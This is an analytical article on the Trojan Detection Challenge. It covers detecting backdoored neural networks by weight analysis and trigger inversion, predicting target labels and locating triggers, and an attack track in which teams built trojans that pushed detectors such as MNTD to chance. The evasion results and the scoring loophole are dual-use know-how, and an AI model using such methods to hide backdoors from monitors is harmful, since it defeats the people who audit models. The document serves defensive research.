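### Why sorting the weights matters

The method described so far assumes that a given position in the list means the same thing in every network, which is not true of networks trained separately from random starting weights.

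Suppose a layer has two hidden units, which are neurons between the network's input and output. Unit A has incoming weights of 0.9 and −0.2, and unit B has 0.1 and 0.4. Swapping the two units along with their outgoing connections doesn't change the function the network computes, but it changes the list of incoming weights from (0.9, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.4, 0.9, −0.2). A classifier that compares the first entries of the two lists is comparing 0.9 with 0.1, which belong to different units. Training from a random start is equally likely to produce any order, and a layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders.

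Huster and colleagues solve this by sorting the values in each tensor from smallest to largest. Both lists in the example become (−0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9). The first position then always holds the tensor's smallest weight, the middle position its median, and the last its largest, whatever order the units are in. Sorting loses track of which unit each weight belongs to, but it keeps every value. They also tried more elaborate ways of removing the arbitrary order, such as aligning the networks with one another before detection, but none reliably beat sorting.

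The Exness statistics probably had the same advantage, because a layer's mean, standard deviation and largest value do not change when its units are reordered. A sorted tensor is in effect a very detailed set of such statistics.

On the challenge's networks, the difference was large. The table gives the average AUROC that Huster and colleagues found without and with sorting:

| Image collection | Without sorting (%) | With sorting (%) |
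|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 71 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 |
| GTSRB | 44 | 90 |

Huster and colleagues computed these scores using only the 250 labelled training networks for each collection, so they are not competition scores. They repeatedly held out 10% of the networks for testing and trained on the rest. They fixed the classifier's one adjustable setting at a value that had worked in other experiments, to avoid tuning it to these networks.

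The unsorted scores for MNIST and GTSRB are about what guessing would give. Selecting parameters makes this kind of failure likely, because with about 225 training networks, the best of a million useless parameters would reach an AUROC of nearly 70% by luck. The selection step therefore always finds parameters that look useful, and only testing on held-out networks can show that they are noise.

The unsorted method separated the CIFAR-100 networks perfectly, which is odd because it should have struggled if the order of the units were random there too. Huster and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps planting the trojans moved most of the weights in some tensor in the same direction, so that every position was informative and the order hardly mattered.

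These results explain a good part of the track's outcome. A simple method, with no leaderboard to tune it on, scored perfectly on two collections and about 90% on the other two, while the best published detector the organisers ran scored 73.7% overall. The simple method still did not match the winning team, Exness, which must have scored about 99.7% or more on every collection. Exness could train on all 250 labelled networks per collection and could also use networks from other tracks, and its regressors may have used combinations of statistics that a linear rule cannot.

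Sorting can also make detection worse. In TrojAI's round 11, the networks all started from the same pretrained weights, so their units were already in a common order. Sorting lowered the AUROC from 100% to 80% for one type of network and from 98% to 81% for another. It should therefore help only when the networks started from different random weights.

### How Huster and colleagues' account differs from the organisers'

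Huster and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks as ResNet18, a standard residual network, but the organisers call them Wide Residual Networks, which have more channels per layer. This discrepancy probably does not affect the result.

The organisers write that they made each trojaned network by training a clean network further. They also write that all of the challenge's networks started from random weights. Both can be true if they trained many clean networks from separate random starts and used a different one for each trojaned network. The results in the table fit this reading. If all the trojaned networks had come from one clean network, their units would share an order, and the unsorted method should have worked on every collection.

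The last difference is in the available data. Huster and colleagues tested on held-out training networks because, they say, only the training networks have public labels. But the news section of the Trojan Detection Challenge website announced in February 2023 that the validation labels were available, so they could have tested on 250 more networks per collection.

### Is the sign in the weights a sign of the trojan?

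Weight analysis may have done so well because it detected a side effect of training rather than the trojans themselves. The trojaned networks started as clean ones and went through a second stage of training, which can change the size of a network's weights whether or not it plants a trojan. A classifier trained on labelled examples would use that difference as readily as one caused by a trojan, and the competition's rules allowed this.

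Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks from scratch on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing. Some were clean, and the rest had either a checkerboard trigger, which changes few pixels, or a watermark trigger, which changes each pixel only slightly. These resemble the challenge's patch and blended triggers. The trojaned networks did not start from finished clean ones, so a detector could not have relied on signs of a second stage of training. With sorting, about 20 training networks were enough for an AUROC above 95%.

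They then trained the detector on clean networks and networks with one kind of trigger, and tested it on clean networks and networks with the other kind:

| Network type | Trigger in training | Trigger in testing | Without sorting (%) | With sorting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 48 | 83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 45 | 97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 63 | 100 |
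| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 47 | 99 |

The detector evidently learned a sign that was not specific to one trigger. Learning a second behaviour alongside the main task seems to change the overall distribution of the weights in a similar way for quite different triggers. But nobody had tried to hide these trojans. The experiment makes it more plausible that the challenge's winners detected something about trojans themselves, though they may also have benefited from the organisers' training recipe.

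### Where weight analysis fails

Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 labelled networks of the same architecture, although a few were enough for some of the challenge's networks. In TrojAI's round 9, which used language models, the 210 training networks were split among nine combinations of task and architecture. Each classifier had only about 23, and many did poorly. After Huster and colleagues added the networks from the round's test set, which was three times as large, every classifier reached at least 60%, and the average was 77%.

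Someone who downloads a single suspicious network from the internet usually has no labelled networks of the same architecture, let alone 50.

Their results on the leaderboards of TrojAI's active rounds show what happens when the training networks do not resemble the test networks. The table compares the AUROC of their main version, which does not sort, with that of the best competing method in each round:

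| TrojAI round | Type of network | Linear weight classification (%) | Best competitor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 96 | 96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 99 | 96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 52 | 93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | Question answering | 97 | 99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 89 | 100 |

Huster and colleagues came close to the best result in four or five of the six rounds, which is impressive because they used the same method in every round, while competitors generally tailored theirs to each one. But in round 13, the test networks came from a different distribution than the training networks and had different triggers. All seven versions of the method they tried scored between 51% and 56%.

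Only one entry in that round exceeded 80%, and it used a form of trigger inversion. This fits how the two approaches work. Trigger inversion tests whether some small pattern forces a label, which is true of a trojaned network wherever it comes from. A weight classifier learns only what separated the trojaned and clean networks in its training set. The Fashion-MNIST experiment shows that what it learns can carry over to a new trigger, but round 13 shows that it can also fail completely. It is not clear how large a change from the training set makes a classifier fail.

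NIST cautions on its leaderboard page that TrojAI scores apply to the specific dataset and do not indicate how good a detector is in general. The same is true of the 99.98% score in the Trojan Detection Track.

### Network size and later work

Huster and colleagues also suspect that weight analysis works best on networks with little spare capacity. A network much larger than its task requires can store a trojan in parts it hardly uses, while a trojan in a network that needs all its parameters has to disturb something the network uses. On question answering, the hardest of the three tasks in round 9, their method did better on the smaller language models than on the largest one. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) makes the same point about networks whose capacity is small for their task.

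The challenge's convolutional networks show a similar pattern. Without sorting, the AUROC rises from 54% on MNIST, the easiest task, to 71% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CIFAR-100, the hardest. This could easily be a coincidence, since there are only three collections and two architectures. But if the conjecture is right, the competition's small networks were a favourable test for weight analysis, and trojans in much larger networks could be harder to find with it.

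Researchers have continued to develop the approach. The TrojAI final report has a chapter on weight analysis, which covers the linear method and the sorting of tensors. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) describes a detector that resembles the Exness entry but uses only the final layer. For each class, it computes statistics such as the absolute mean and standard deviation of the weights, and the average angular distance between that class's weights and those of the other classes. A class with abnormal values is a sign of a trojan. Because the method compares classes within one network, it is closer to the work of Fields and colleagues than to that of Huster and colleagues, who compare whole networks.

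None of this newer work appears to use the challenge's own networks, and the 2024 study may be the most recent published analysis of them. The networks are still publicly available, and the test set for this track is a single 7.7-gigabyte download, Trojan Detection Challenge's *Detection Track Test Set* (2022).

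## Predicting the target label and locating the trigger

A defender may know that a network is trojaned without knowing its target label, which is the wrong answer the attacker can force, or its trigger, which the defender would have to look for in incoming images. Mazeika and colleagues set up the two analysis tracks because a defender may need both to protect a system or to understand what the attacker wanted. Every network in these tracks was trojaned, and each track had 500 labelled networks for training and 1,000 for the final test.

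### Results for the target label

Accuracy decided this track, and the chance level depends on the number of classes, which is 10 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 43 for GTSRB and 100 for CIFAR-100. With a quarter of the networks from each collection, a random guess is right with probability

(1/10 + 1/10 + 1/43 + 1/100) / 4 ≈ 0.058.

Guessing would therefore get about 58 of 1,000 networks right, a score of about 5.8%. The table gives the scores that Mazeika and colleagues report and the number of errors calculated from them.

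| Detector | Type | Accuracy (%) | Wrong labels, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRI | Team | 98.6 | 14 |
| PurdueRutgers | Team | 96.2 | 38 |
| Exness | Team | 95.5 | 45 |
| Neural Cleanse | Baseline | 55.7 | 443 |
| ABS | Baseline | 41.6 | 584 |
| MNTD | Baseline | 28.6 | 714 |

The gap of 24 networks between HRI and PurdueRutgers is probably too large to be due to chance, but the gap of seven between PurdueRutgers and Exness could easily be due to chance.

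All three baselines did much better than chance. Neural Cleanse was right almost ten times as often as random guessing would be. This task is easier for it than detection in one respect, because it only has to compare the labels of one network with each other. It also cannot have depended entirely on small triggers. Half of the test networks had blended triggers, so at least 57 of its 557 correct answers were for blended attacks.

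MNTD had only about 125 labelled networks per image collection to learn from, a handicap that has little to do with how well the organisers hid their trojans. For CIFAR-100, that is little more than one example per label. If the organisers drew the labels at random, about 28 of the 100 labels would not appear in the training set, and a classifier that treats each label as a separate category can't learn to predict the missing ones.

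Even if all 14 errors by HRI, the winning entry, were on CIFAR-100 networks, it would have been right on 94.4% of that collection. By the same arithmetic, HRI cannot have reached that accuracy by learning each label separately from examples. Its method must have treated the labels alike, as trigger inversion does by running the same search for each label. Another possibility is comparing the final-layer weights of the different classes, as the earlier work on trojan signatures did.

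### K-Arm: spending effort on the promising labels

PurdueRutgers' entry is the best documented of the three leading entries. Mazeika and colleagues write that the team's submissions to both analysis tracks combined methods from two published detectors, K-Arm and PixelBackdoor. K-Arm selects which labels to work on, and PixelBackdoor searches for a trigger once the label is fixed.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, start from the problem that Neural Cleanse is slow because it runs a full search for every label. They report that it needed more than 55 hours for a single network with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The competition's networks are much smaller, but Neural Cleanse would still need 250 × (10 + 10 + 43 + 100) = 40,750 searches for the target label test set.

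As a shortcut, Neural Cleanse can search briefly for a trigger for every label, then continue only with the few labels whose masks are smallest so far. Shen and colleagues found that this often discards the target label. In one TrojAI network with 14 labels, the target label's mask was still larger than most others after ten steps, so keeping only the five labels with the smallest masks permanently excluded it.

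Their alternative, K-Arm, is based on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between trying every slot machine and returning to the ones that have paid well. In K-Arm, each label is a machine (an "arm"), and each play is a short stretch of optimisation. For all-to-one trojans like the competition's, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the network on clean images and look at the raw score it gives each label. Keep a label only if its score is in the top quarter on at least 65% of the images.
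2. Give every remaining label two rounds of search. A round is an optimisation like that of Neural Cleanse. It ends when the search finds a smaller mask than before that still sends more than 99% of the images to the label, or when ten passes over the images have failed to produce one.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is above 0.3, choose the label with the best record so far. Otherwise, choose a label at random.
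4. Run one more round for the chosen label, update its record, and go back to step 3.
5. Stop when some mask is small enough or when time runs out. The label with the smallest mask is the suspected target.

Step 1 works because an attacker normally trains the network on many triggered images from other classes, all given the target label. The network also learns to associate the target label with ordinary features of those classes, so it gives that label a fairly high score even on clean images. On ImageNet networks with all-to-one trojans, this step cut the candidate labels from 1,000 to 20.

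The record in step 3 is a number that Shen and colleagues compute for each label:

A = (first mask size − current mask size) / time spent + β / current mask size.

(Their printed formula has the two mask sizes the other way round, presumably by mistake, since that would penalise a label whose mask is shrinking and contradict their explanation.) The first term is the speed at which the mask has been shrinking. The second term is large when the mask is already small, and the constant β, which they set to 100,000, determines its weight.

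Suppose the mask for label 3 has shrunk from 20,000 to 8,000 in ten units of time, and the mask for label 7 from 9,000 to 7,500. Label 3 scores 1,200 + 12.5 and label 7 scores 150 + 13.3, so K-Arm would continue with label 3 even though label 7 has the smaller mask. Once masks shrink to about 300, the second term is about 333 and usually matters more, because the masks are shrinking more slowly by then.

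The random choice in step 3 keeps a poor start from permanently excluding the true label. Shen and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 trojaned networks from each of TrojAI's first four rounds. After step 2, the true target label had the smallest mask in only 60% to 70% of them. By the end of the procedure, the share was around 90%. In the remaining 10% or so, the true label never ranked first, and they left those cases to future work.

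K-Arm was also more accurate than searching every label to the end. In TrojAI's first round, its AUROC was 0.90 and that of Neural Cleanse was 0.73, in less than half the time. Part of the explanation Shen and colleagues give is that an exhaustive search works just as hard on the clean labels, and with enough effort it finds small natural patterns for them too, such as an animal's nose or a symbol on a sign. These compete with the trojan for the smallest mask. (K-Arm has a further step for telling natural patterns from trojans that affect only one class, but the competition had no trojans of that kind.)

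It is less clear how much of this carried over to the competition. Step 1 may have been of little use, since the organisers trained their trojaned networks to stay similar to clean ones, which would reduce differences such as a raised score for one label. Shen and colleagues devised an attack on this step that penalises high scores for the target label on clean images. The settings would also have needed adjusting, because β = 100,000 suits images much larger than 32 by 32 pixels. Mazeika and colleagues remark that trigger inversion methods usually need no training networks but benefit from tuning, and the 500 labelled networks were enough for that.

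PurdueRutgers did considerably better than the 90% in Shen and colleagues' experiment, which fits with the competition's easier conditions, since it had only all-to-one trojans and TrojAI mixed several kinds. The team's result on blended triggers is more surprising, because Shen and colleagues put large triggers outside the scope of K-Arm. Even if all 38 of the team's errors were on blended attacks, it would have named the right label for 92.4% of those networks.

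### Results for the trigger's location

The Trigger Synthesis Track used only patch attacks, and its measure was IoU, the number of pixels that the predicted and true masks share divided by the number in at least one of them. This is a severe measure for small patches. If the true trigger is a square of 5 by 5 pixels, some plausible predictions would score as follows:

| Prediction | Pixels in both | Pixels in at least one | IoU (%) |
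|---|---|---|---|
| Right size, off by one pixel across and one down | 16 | 34 | 47 |
| Right size, off by one across and two down | 12 | 38 | 32 |
| Right size, off by two across and two down | 9 | 41 | 22 |
| Right centre, but 7 by 7 | 25 | 49 | 51 |
| Right centre, but 3 by 3 | 9 | 25 | 36 |

A prediction can thus tell a defender almost exactly where to look and still score about 30%. The scores on the test set, from Mazeika and colleagues, were these:

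| Detector | Type | Mean IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HRI | Team | 28.4 |
| PurdueRutgers | Team | 28.1 |
| Exness | Team | 11.1 |
| Neural Cleanse | Baseline | 6.6 |
| MNTD | Baseline | 5.5 |

These are averages over 1,000 networks, and very different results can produce an average of 28.4%. Every prediction might be off by a pixel or two, or 284 predictions might be perfect and the other 716 miss entirely. A method could also find every trigger in one image collection and almost none in the other three. This is plausible because most winning entries used different methods for different collections.

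Mazeika and colleagues write that HRI's predicted masks overlap the true trigger "most of the time", while MNTD's often do not. If "most" means at least half of the networks, the average IoU among those with any overlap was between 28% and 57%, roughly what the near misses in the table above would score. So HRI probably found the right area in at least half of the networks, but the exact rectangle in far fewer.

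MNTD's IoU of 5.5% may be no better than a guess made with no information about the trigger. A mask covering an entire 32 by 32 pixel image has an IoU of 2.4% with a 5 by 5 patch and 9.8% with a 10 by 10 patch.

HRI's lead of 0.3 percentage points over PurdueRutgers is too small to mean much. If the IoU varies widely between networks, as it would if some predictions nearly matched the trigger and others missed it, the average over 1,000 networks has a random error of about one percentage point. The lead earned HRI the $5,000 first prize, while the Trojan Detection Challenge prize list gives $2,000 for second place.

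### PixelBackdoor: searching without a mask

Neural Cleanse scores low partly because of how it searches for triggers, which *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) examines in detail. The network's input depends on the product of the mask and the pattern, so the optimiser has to adjust both together and tends to get stuck in solutions that are far from the best. It also tends to leave many pixels with small mask values, which it cannot remove without breaking the trigger.

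In one example, Neural Cleanse searched for a pattern that would make a clean CIFAR-10 network classify aeroplanes as dogs. The pattern it found altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of the images. Counting every altered pixel as part of the trigger would limit the IoU with a 5 by 5 patch to 25/725, or 3.4%. A stricter cut-off would give a smaller mask, but the score would then depend on the choice of cut-off.

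PixelBackdoor, their own method, has no mask. For each pixel and colour channel, it has two variables, a for making the value brighter and b for making it darker. Both pass through the function

u(z) = ½ (tanh(z) + 1),

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The altered image is

x′ = x + 255 · u(a) − 255 · u(b),

cut off at the limits of valid pixel values. With z = −3, u is 0.0025, a change of less than one step on the scale from 0 to 255. With z = 0, the change is 127.5, and with z = 3 it is 254. The function is nearly flat at both ends, so a pixel that the search has left almost unchanged tends to stay that way, and so does one that it has changed completely.

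Two variables are necessary because a single tanh running from −1 (fully darker) to +1 (fully brighter) would put "no change" in the middle, at the steepest part of the curve, where the optimiser can hardly settle. With a separate curve for each direction, "no change" lies on the flat part of both.

The quantity that PixelBackdoor minimises is

loss(f(x′), y) + α · Σ [max u(a/10) + max u(b/10)].

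The first part is small when the network f outputs the label y for the altered images. The sum runs over the pixels, and each maximum is over the three colour channels, so the sum acts as a smoothed count of changed pixels. A pixel adds about the same amount to the sum whether the search alters one of its channels or all three. This suits the trigger synthesis networks, whose patches have a random value in each channel. The method raises or lowers α during the search, depending on how often the trigger currently works.

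For the aeroplane example, PixelBackdoor needed 39 pixels and worked on 83% of the images. Over all pairs of classes in the same network, its patterns worked on 78% of images on average, compared with 66% for those of Neural Cleanse. When Tao and colleagues trimmed the Neural Cleanse patterns to the same number of pixels as PixelBackdoor's, their success rate fell to 40%.

These tests used clean networks, which have no true trigger to compare with. For trojaned networks, the most relevant test is one in which Tao and colleagues replaced K-Arm's search, which was based on Neural Cleanse, with their own. K-Arm's accuracy on 300 TrojAI networks rose by two percentage points, from close to 90%.

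This is very likely what PurdueRutgers did, with K-Arm choosing the label for each round and PixelBackdoor running the search. Mazeika and colleagues say only that the team combined methods from the two papers. The PixelBackdoor researchers worked at Purdue and Rutgers, which matches the team's name, and the two papers share most of their authors. In the trigger synthesis track, the pixels that PixelBackdoor changed would serve as the mask.

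Minimising the number of pixels may recover only part of the true mask. If 9 of the 25 pixels in a patch are enough to set off the trojan, PixelBackdoor's objective favours those nine alone, which gives an IoU of 36%. A team could correct for this because it knew that every trigger was a rectangle. If the nine pixels included two opposite corners of the patch, the smallest rectangle around them would match the true mask exactly. Whether PurdueRutgers did this is not public.

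### The HRI and Exness entries

HRI won both tracks, but the written record of its method is a remark by Mazeika and colleagues that HRI and Exness used trigger inversion. HRI's talks at the December workshop probably give the most detailed account, and the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Competition Workshop* page links to a recording.

The scores suggest fairly strongly that HRI searched for triggers label by label on at least some of the networks. It is unclear whether HRI improved on the published search methods or mainly tuned them well. Its trigger synthesis score is practically the same as PurdueRutgers's, which does not suggest a much better search. Its lead on target labels might then come from other evidence, such as the weights, but this is a guess.

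In the interview that Exness published, Pleskov says the team worked on all its tasks at once because solving one helped with another. A single search is unlikely to have worked for every network, though. *BEAGLE* (2023), a paper on analysing trojan attacks after the fact, argues that an inversion technique that works against one attack may not work against another.

### Why the right label does not require the right trigger

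Exness correctly predicted the target label for only seven fewer networks than PurdueRutgers, but its IoU was well under half as high. Evidently, a team can be very good at predicting the label and still be poor at locating the trigger. The two tracks used different networks, so the comparison is not exact, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that forces each label, then predicts the label with the smallest pattern as the target. If a 10-pixel pattern forces label 8 and every other label needs at least 60 pixels, the method predicts 8. This prediction can be correct even if the 10 pixels are in the opposite corner of the image from the attacker's patch, in which case the IoU is zero.

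There is good evidence that such alternative patterns exist. Neural Cleanse recovered misplaced but working patterns from two face-recognition networks. Even clean networks have them. Tao and colleagues found a pattern of 822 pixels, less than 2% of the image, that made a clean, publicly available ImageNet network classify 70% of unseen sea turtle photographs as kangaroos.

Tao and colleagues' tests on the WaNet attack are perhaps the clearest case of a method finding the right label without finding the attacker's trigger. WaNet's trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, so there is no patch to find. Neural Cleanse missed all four WaNet networks they tested, on four image collections. PixelBackdoor flagged all four because its pattern for the target label was much smaller than its patterns for the other labels. Tao and colleagues traced this to simple features, such as curly lines,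 that the networks had learned during the trojan training. Something similar may explain how PurdueRutgers handled blended triggers in the target label track.

Research on trigger inversion has mostly tested whether a recovered trigger works, without treating a wrong location as a failure. *UNICORN* (2023), a later inversion method for several kinds of trigger, recovered triggers with an average attack success rate of 95.6% over eight attacks, but that figure doesn't measure whether the triggers were in the right place. The Trigger Synthesis Track was unusually strict by comparison, and the published methods that teams started from were designed for a different goal.

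The looser standard is enough for someone deciding whether to use a network, since they need to know only that some small pattern forces it to output a certain label. But someone who wants to find the attacker's images in a log of past inputs needs the real trigger.

### The organisers' reply

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that planting one trojan may inadvertently create several working triggers (citing Qiao and colleagues, 2019), and that a perfect IoU may therefore not be a reasonable expectation. They say their networks are less prone to this than ordinary trojaned networks because they penalised each network during training for responding to incorrect triggers. This, they write, "makes our trigger synthesis task well-defined".

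The reply is partly right. An ordinary trojan often responds to random patterns, in which case there is no single correct answer. With the organisers' training, a pattern that differs randomly from the true trigger will usually do nothing. But there are three reasons to doubt that the true trigger was the only small pattern that worked.

Training a network to ignore every wrong trigger is hard because there are so many. A coloured patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 75 values, each 0 or 1, which allows 2⁷⁵ patterns, or about 4 × 10²². Training can include only a tiny sample of them. A network that has learned to ignore this sample will probably ignore other random patterns too. Trigger inversion instead follows the network's gradients towards patterns that still work, so it is likely to find the exceptions that training did not cover.

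Natural patterns can also mislead the search for a trigger. If a trojaned network started from a clean network with a weakness like the one that made sea turtles be classified as kangaroos, it has probably kept that weakness. When the weakness favours the target label, the search can find it instead of the trigger. When it favours another label, it can lead to a wrong answer in the target label track, but the high scores in that track show that this was rare.

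Third, the results themselves suggest that many of the networks responded, at least weakly, to part of the trigger or to something near it. If the networks responded only to the exact trigger, a successful search would have found nearly all of it and a failed one would have found nothing useful, so the IoU would be close to either 100% or zero in most cases. Instead, HRI's masks overlapped the true trigger most of the time, with an average IoU of 28.4%. This evidence is not conclusive, because HRI may have located the patch by some means other than a working trigger, and a few hundred perfect predictions with many slight overlaps would also fit the results.

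Training for specificity gives the task a single right answer, but it also makes that answer harder to find, because nearly correct patterns no longer guide the optimiser. Low scores could mean that several patterns worked, or that only one worked and the searches could not find it.

Even if the trigger is known to be a rectangle, a 32 by 32 pixel image contains 278,784 possible rectangles. Someone who knew the target label could in principle search each one for a working pattern, but at one second per rectangle this would take more than three days per network, and the test set had 1,000 networks. Other researchers have tried to narrow the search with general assumptions about what triggers look like. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, call the enormous number of possible triggers a major challenge for inversion, and favour patterns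 with a simple shape. *DISTIL* (2025) uses the suspect network's gradients to steer an image-generating diffusion model towards patterns that closely resemble real triggers.

One could separate the two explanations for the low scores by adding the patterns that the leading teams found to clean images and measuring how often the network outputs the target label. If patterns in the wrong place usually worked, the networks had several triggers, and a low IoU is a poor measure of how well a team understood the trojan. If they rarely worked, the searches failed. The organisers could not run this test on the submissions, because entrants submitted only the masks and not the patterns inside them.

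## The Evasive Trojans Track: building trojans that published detectors miss

In the detection and analysis tracks, the organisers chose how to hide the trojans, so detectors only had to handle that one method. A real attacker might find a better one. The Evasive Trojans Track had entrants act as attackers and measured how well three existing detectors could find the trojans they built. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as an entirely new problem setting.

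### The task

The procedure had six steps:

1. Entrants download 200 clean MNIST networks, which show what ordinary networks of this type look like. They also get code for the architecture and a list of 200 specifications, each with a trigger and a target label.
2. They train 200 trojaned networks, one for each specification, by any procedure they like, and upload the parameters to the organisers' server.
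3. The server adds each network's trigger to a set of test images and measures the attack success rate. If the average over the 200 networks is below 97%, the server rejects the submission without scoring it.
4. The server trains and tests MNTD, the detector that learns to classify networks from their outputs on a few chosen images. It uses five-fold cross-validation on the 200 submitted networks and 200 clean ones that entrants have never seen. It splits both groups into five parts, trains MNTD on four of them (160 trojaned and 160 clean networks), and computes the AUROC on the remaining 40 and 40. It does this five times, with a different part left out each time, and averages the results.
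5. The server runs the two simple detectors, which need no training. One looks for networks that react to random triggers, and the other uses a network's accuracy on ordinary images.
6. The highest of the three AUROCs is the entry's score. Lower is better, and MNTD's AUROC breaks ties.

Taking the highest value makes sense because a defender can run all three detectors, and an attacker who escapes only two of them still gets caught. A defender could do somewhat better by combining the detectors. If the three made independent errors and each had an AUROC of 60%, adding their scores would give an AUROC of about 67%, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

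The 97% requirement applies to the average, so a few networks could fall short of it. If the other 194 trojans worked on every image, six of the 200 networks could be clean, since a clean digit classifier has a success rate of about 10% by chance. This would have helped an entrant very little, because a detector that was otherwise perfect would still reach an AUROC of 98.5%.

The rules set no minimum accuracy on ordinary images. The accuracy-based detector made one unnecessary, because a trojan that visibly reduced this accuracy would raise the detector's AUROC.

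Entrants in this track could also score their own work, which was impossible in the other tracks because the organisers withheld the test labels. The starter kit included code for evaluating a set of trojaned networks. Only the server's clean networks were secret, and entrants had 200 others from the same source. The limit of five test submissions therefore mattered less than in the other tracks, since teams could test their methods themselves as often as their computing power allowed.

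Three days before the test phase opened, *Test Phase Attack Specifications Are Available!* (mmazeika, 2022) released a separate list of specifications, and the server compared the networks built to them with a new set of clean ones. A team therefore could not spend three months perfecting one set of 200 networks, and its method had to work for triggers it had not been tuned on.

The three detectors that decided the score did not include Neural Cleanse or ABS, so MNTD was the only one of the organisers' three main baselines that entries had to evade. The organisers do not explain this, but computing time may have been the reason. Neural Cleanse would need 2,000 separate searches for one submission (200 networks with ten labels each), and every team could submit five times a day during the validation phase.

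### Results

Mazeika and colleagues report the following scores on the test set:

| Entry | Type | Highest AUROC of the three detectors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Di Tang | Team | 49.3 |
| NJUST | Team | 52.6 |
| HRI | Team | 54.2 |
| Evasive trojans | Organisers' baseline | 73.9 |
| Standard trojans | Organisers' baseline | 94.1 |

The last row shows that the detectors worked when nobody tried to hide the trojans. At least one of the three detectors ranked a trojaned network above a clean one 94% of the time. A simplified version of the organisers' method for hiding trojans reduced this to 73.9%, and the three best entries reduced it to about 50%, the level of guessing.

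All the entries had the same broad aim of making trojaned networks as similar as possible to clean ones in whatever the detectors measure.

The order of the top three says little about which method was best. Even a detector that guesses will rarely score exactly 50% on a sample. With 200 trojaned and 200 clean networks, the standard deviation of its AUROC is

√((200 + 200 + 1) / (12 · 200 · 200)) ≈ 0.029,

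or 2.9 percentage points, and MNTD's average over five folds varies by about as much. If all three detectors were guessing independently, the highest of their AUROCs would average a little over 52%. NJUST's 52.6% is almost exactly what a completely undetectable set of trojans would be expected to get. HRI's 54.2% is within the normal range too. The best of each team's five submissions counted, which added another element of luck. The 20 points between HRI and the organisers' evasive baseline are far too many to be due to chance.

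### MNTD at chance

The three winning entries all reduced MNTD to chance level. This is the track's most striking result because, for each entry, MNTD trained on 160 trojaned networks made with the same method as the ones it then had to classify. Its failure therefore cannot be explained by unfamiliar trojans or too few examples.

Mazeika and colleagues write that, as far as they know, this was the first time anyone had completely fooled MNTD "in a white-box manner". Here the term means that the detector was trained on the attacker's own networks. It usually means that someone can see a network's parameters, but MNTD uses only a network's outputs. The claim is credible because the organisers included some of MNTD's inventors, who would probably have heard of an earlier case, though few researchers had tried by then.

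Xu and colleagues, who developed MNTD, had been more optimistic about defending against attackers who know the detector. They proposed a robust version in which the defender sets part of the detector at random when using it and then tunes the rest to fit, so an attacker cannot adapt a trojan to the random part in advance. They reported an AUROC of about 90% against attackers who knew the rest of the system, though the robust version was slightly worse at detecting ordinary trojans.

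The challenge's result does not directly contradict theirs, because the organisers do not mention using the robust version. But the server trained MNTD only after the networks had arrived, which gave it similar protection, since entrants could not have adapted their networks to the finished detector. The winners' trojaned networks therefore probably gave much the same outputs as clean ones on any set of images that MNTD's training could find, rather than just exploiting a weakness in one trained copy of MNTD.

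Xu and colleagues tested their defence against attacks they ran themselves, whereas the challenge had outside teams competing for prizes, with three months to develop their attacks and a copy of the detector to test them on. Results from a competition like this are usually a better guide to how a defence will hold up.

Still, a score at chance level means only that MNTD found no consistent difference in the outputs. The trojans must have left some difference, since the networks reacted to their triggers on at least 97% of images on average, and clean networks do not. None of the three detectors checked the parameters for signs of a trojan, as the winning entry in the detection track had. In the Final Round, entrants detected trojans built with NJUST's method almost perfectly.

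### The flaw in the scoring

The scoring rule treated every AUROC below 50% as a success for the attacker, but an AUROC far below 50% is as informative as one far above it. A detector with an AUROC of 30% ranks the trojaned network above the clean one in 30 of every 100 pairs and below it in the other 70. Reversing the sign of the detector's scores reverses each of these rankings and raises its AUROC to 70%.

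The specificity-based detector, for instance, drops below 50% when the trojaned networks' average predictions on randomly triggered images are more even than those of clean networks, because it then ranks the trojaned networks as the least suspicious. A defender who noticed this could flag networks whose predictions are unusually even. Similarly, the accuracy-based detector drops below 50% if the trojaned networks are more accurate than the clean ones, and a defender could then flag networks with unusually high accuracy.

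A corrected score would use, for each detector, the larger of its AUROC and 100 minus its AUROC:

corrected score = the largest value of max(A, 100 − A) over the three detectors,

where A is a detector's AUROC in per cent. The best possible value is 50. The following two invented entries show the difference that this makes:

| | Entry A (%) | Entry B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNTD | 50 | 52 |
| Accuracy-based detector | 30 | 53 |
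| Specificity-based detector | 45 | 49 |
| Score under the track's rule | 50 | 53 |
| Corrected score | 70 | 53 |

Entry A wins under the track's rule, although a defender could detect its trojans fairly well by reversing the accuracy-based detector. Entry B comes second, even though these three methods can barely detect its trojans.

Mazeika and colleagues call this an unforeseen issue and acknowledge that it gave entrants a reason to push the two simple detectors below 50%. With MNTD at chance, pushing the other two far down removes the risk that one of them lands above 50% by luck, which lowers the expected score from a little over 52% to about 50%. That benefit is small, but the gaps between the prize-winning entries were only 3.3 and 1.6 points, so it could have decided the ranking.

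MNTD is hardly affected, because it learns from labelled examples which direction is suspicious. If trojaned networks differed consistently from clean ones in either direction, it would learn to flag them, so an AUROC slightly below 50% is most likely noise.

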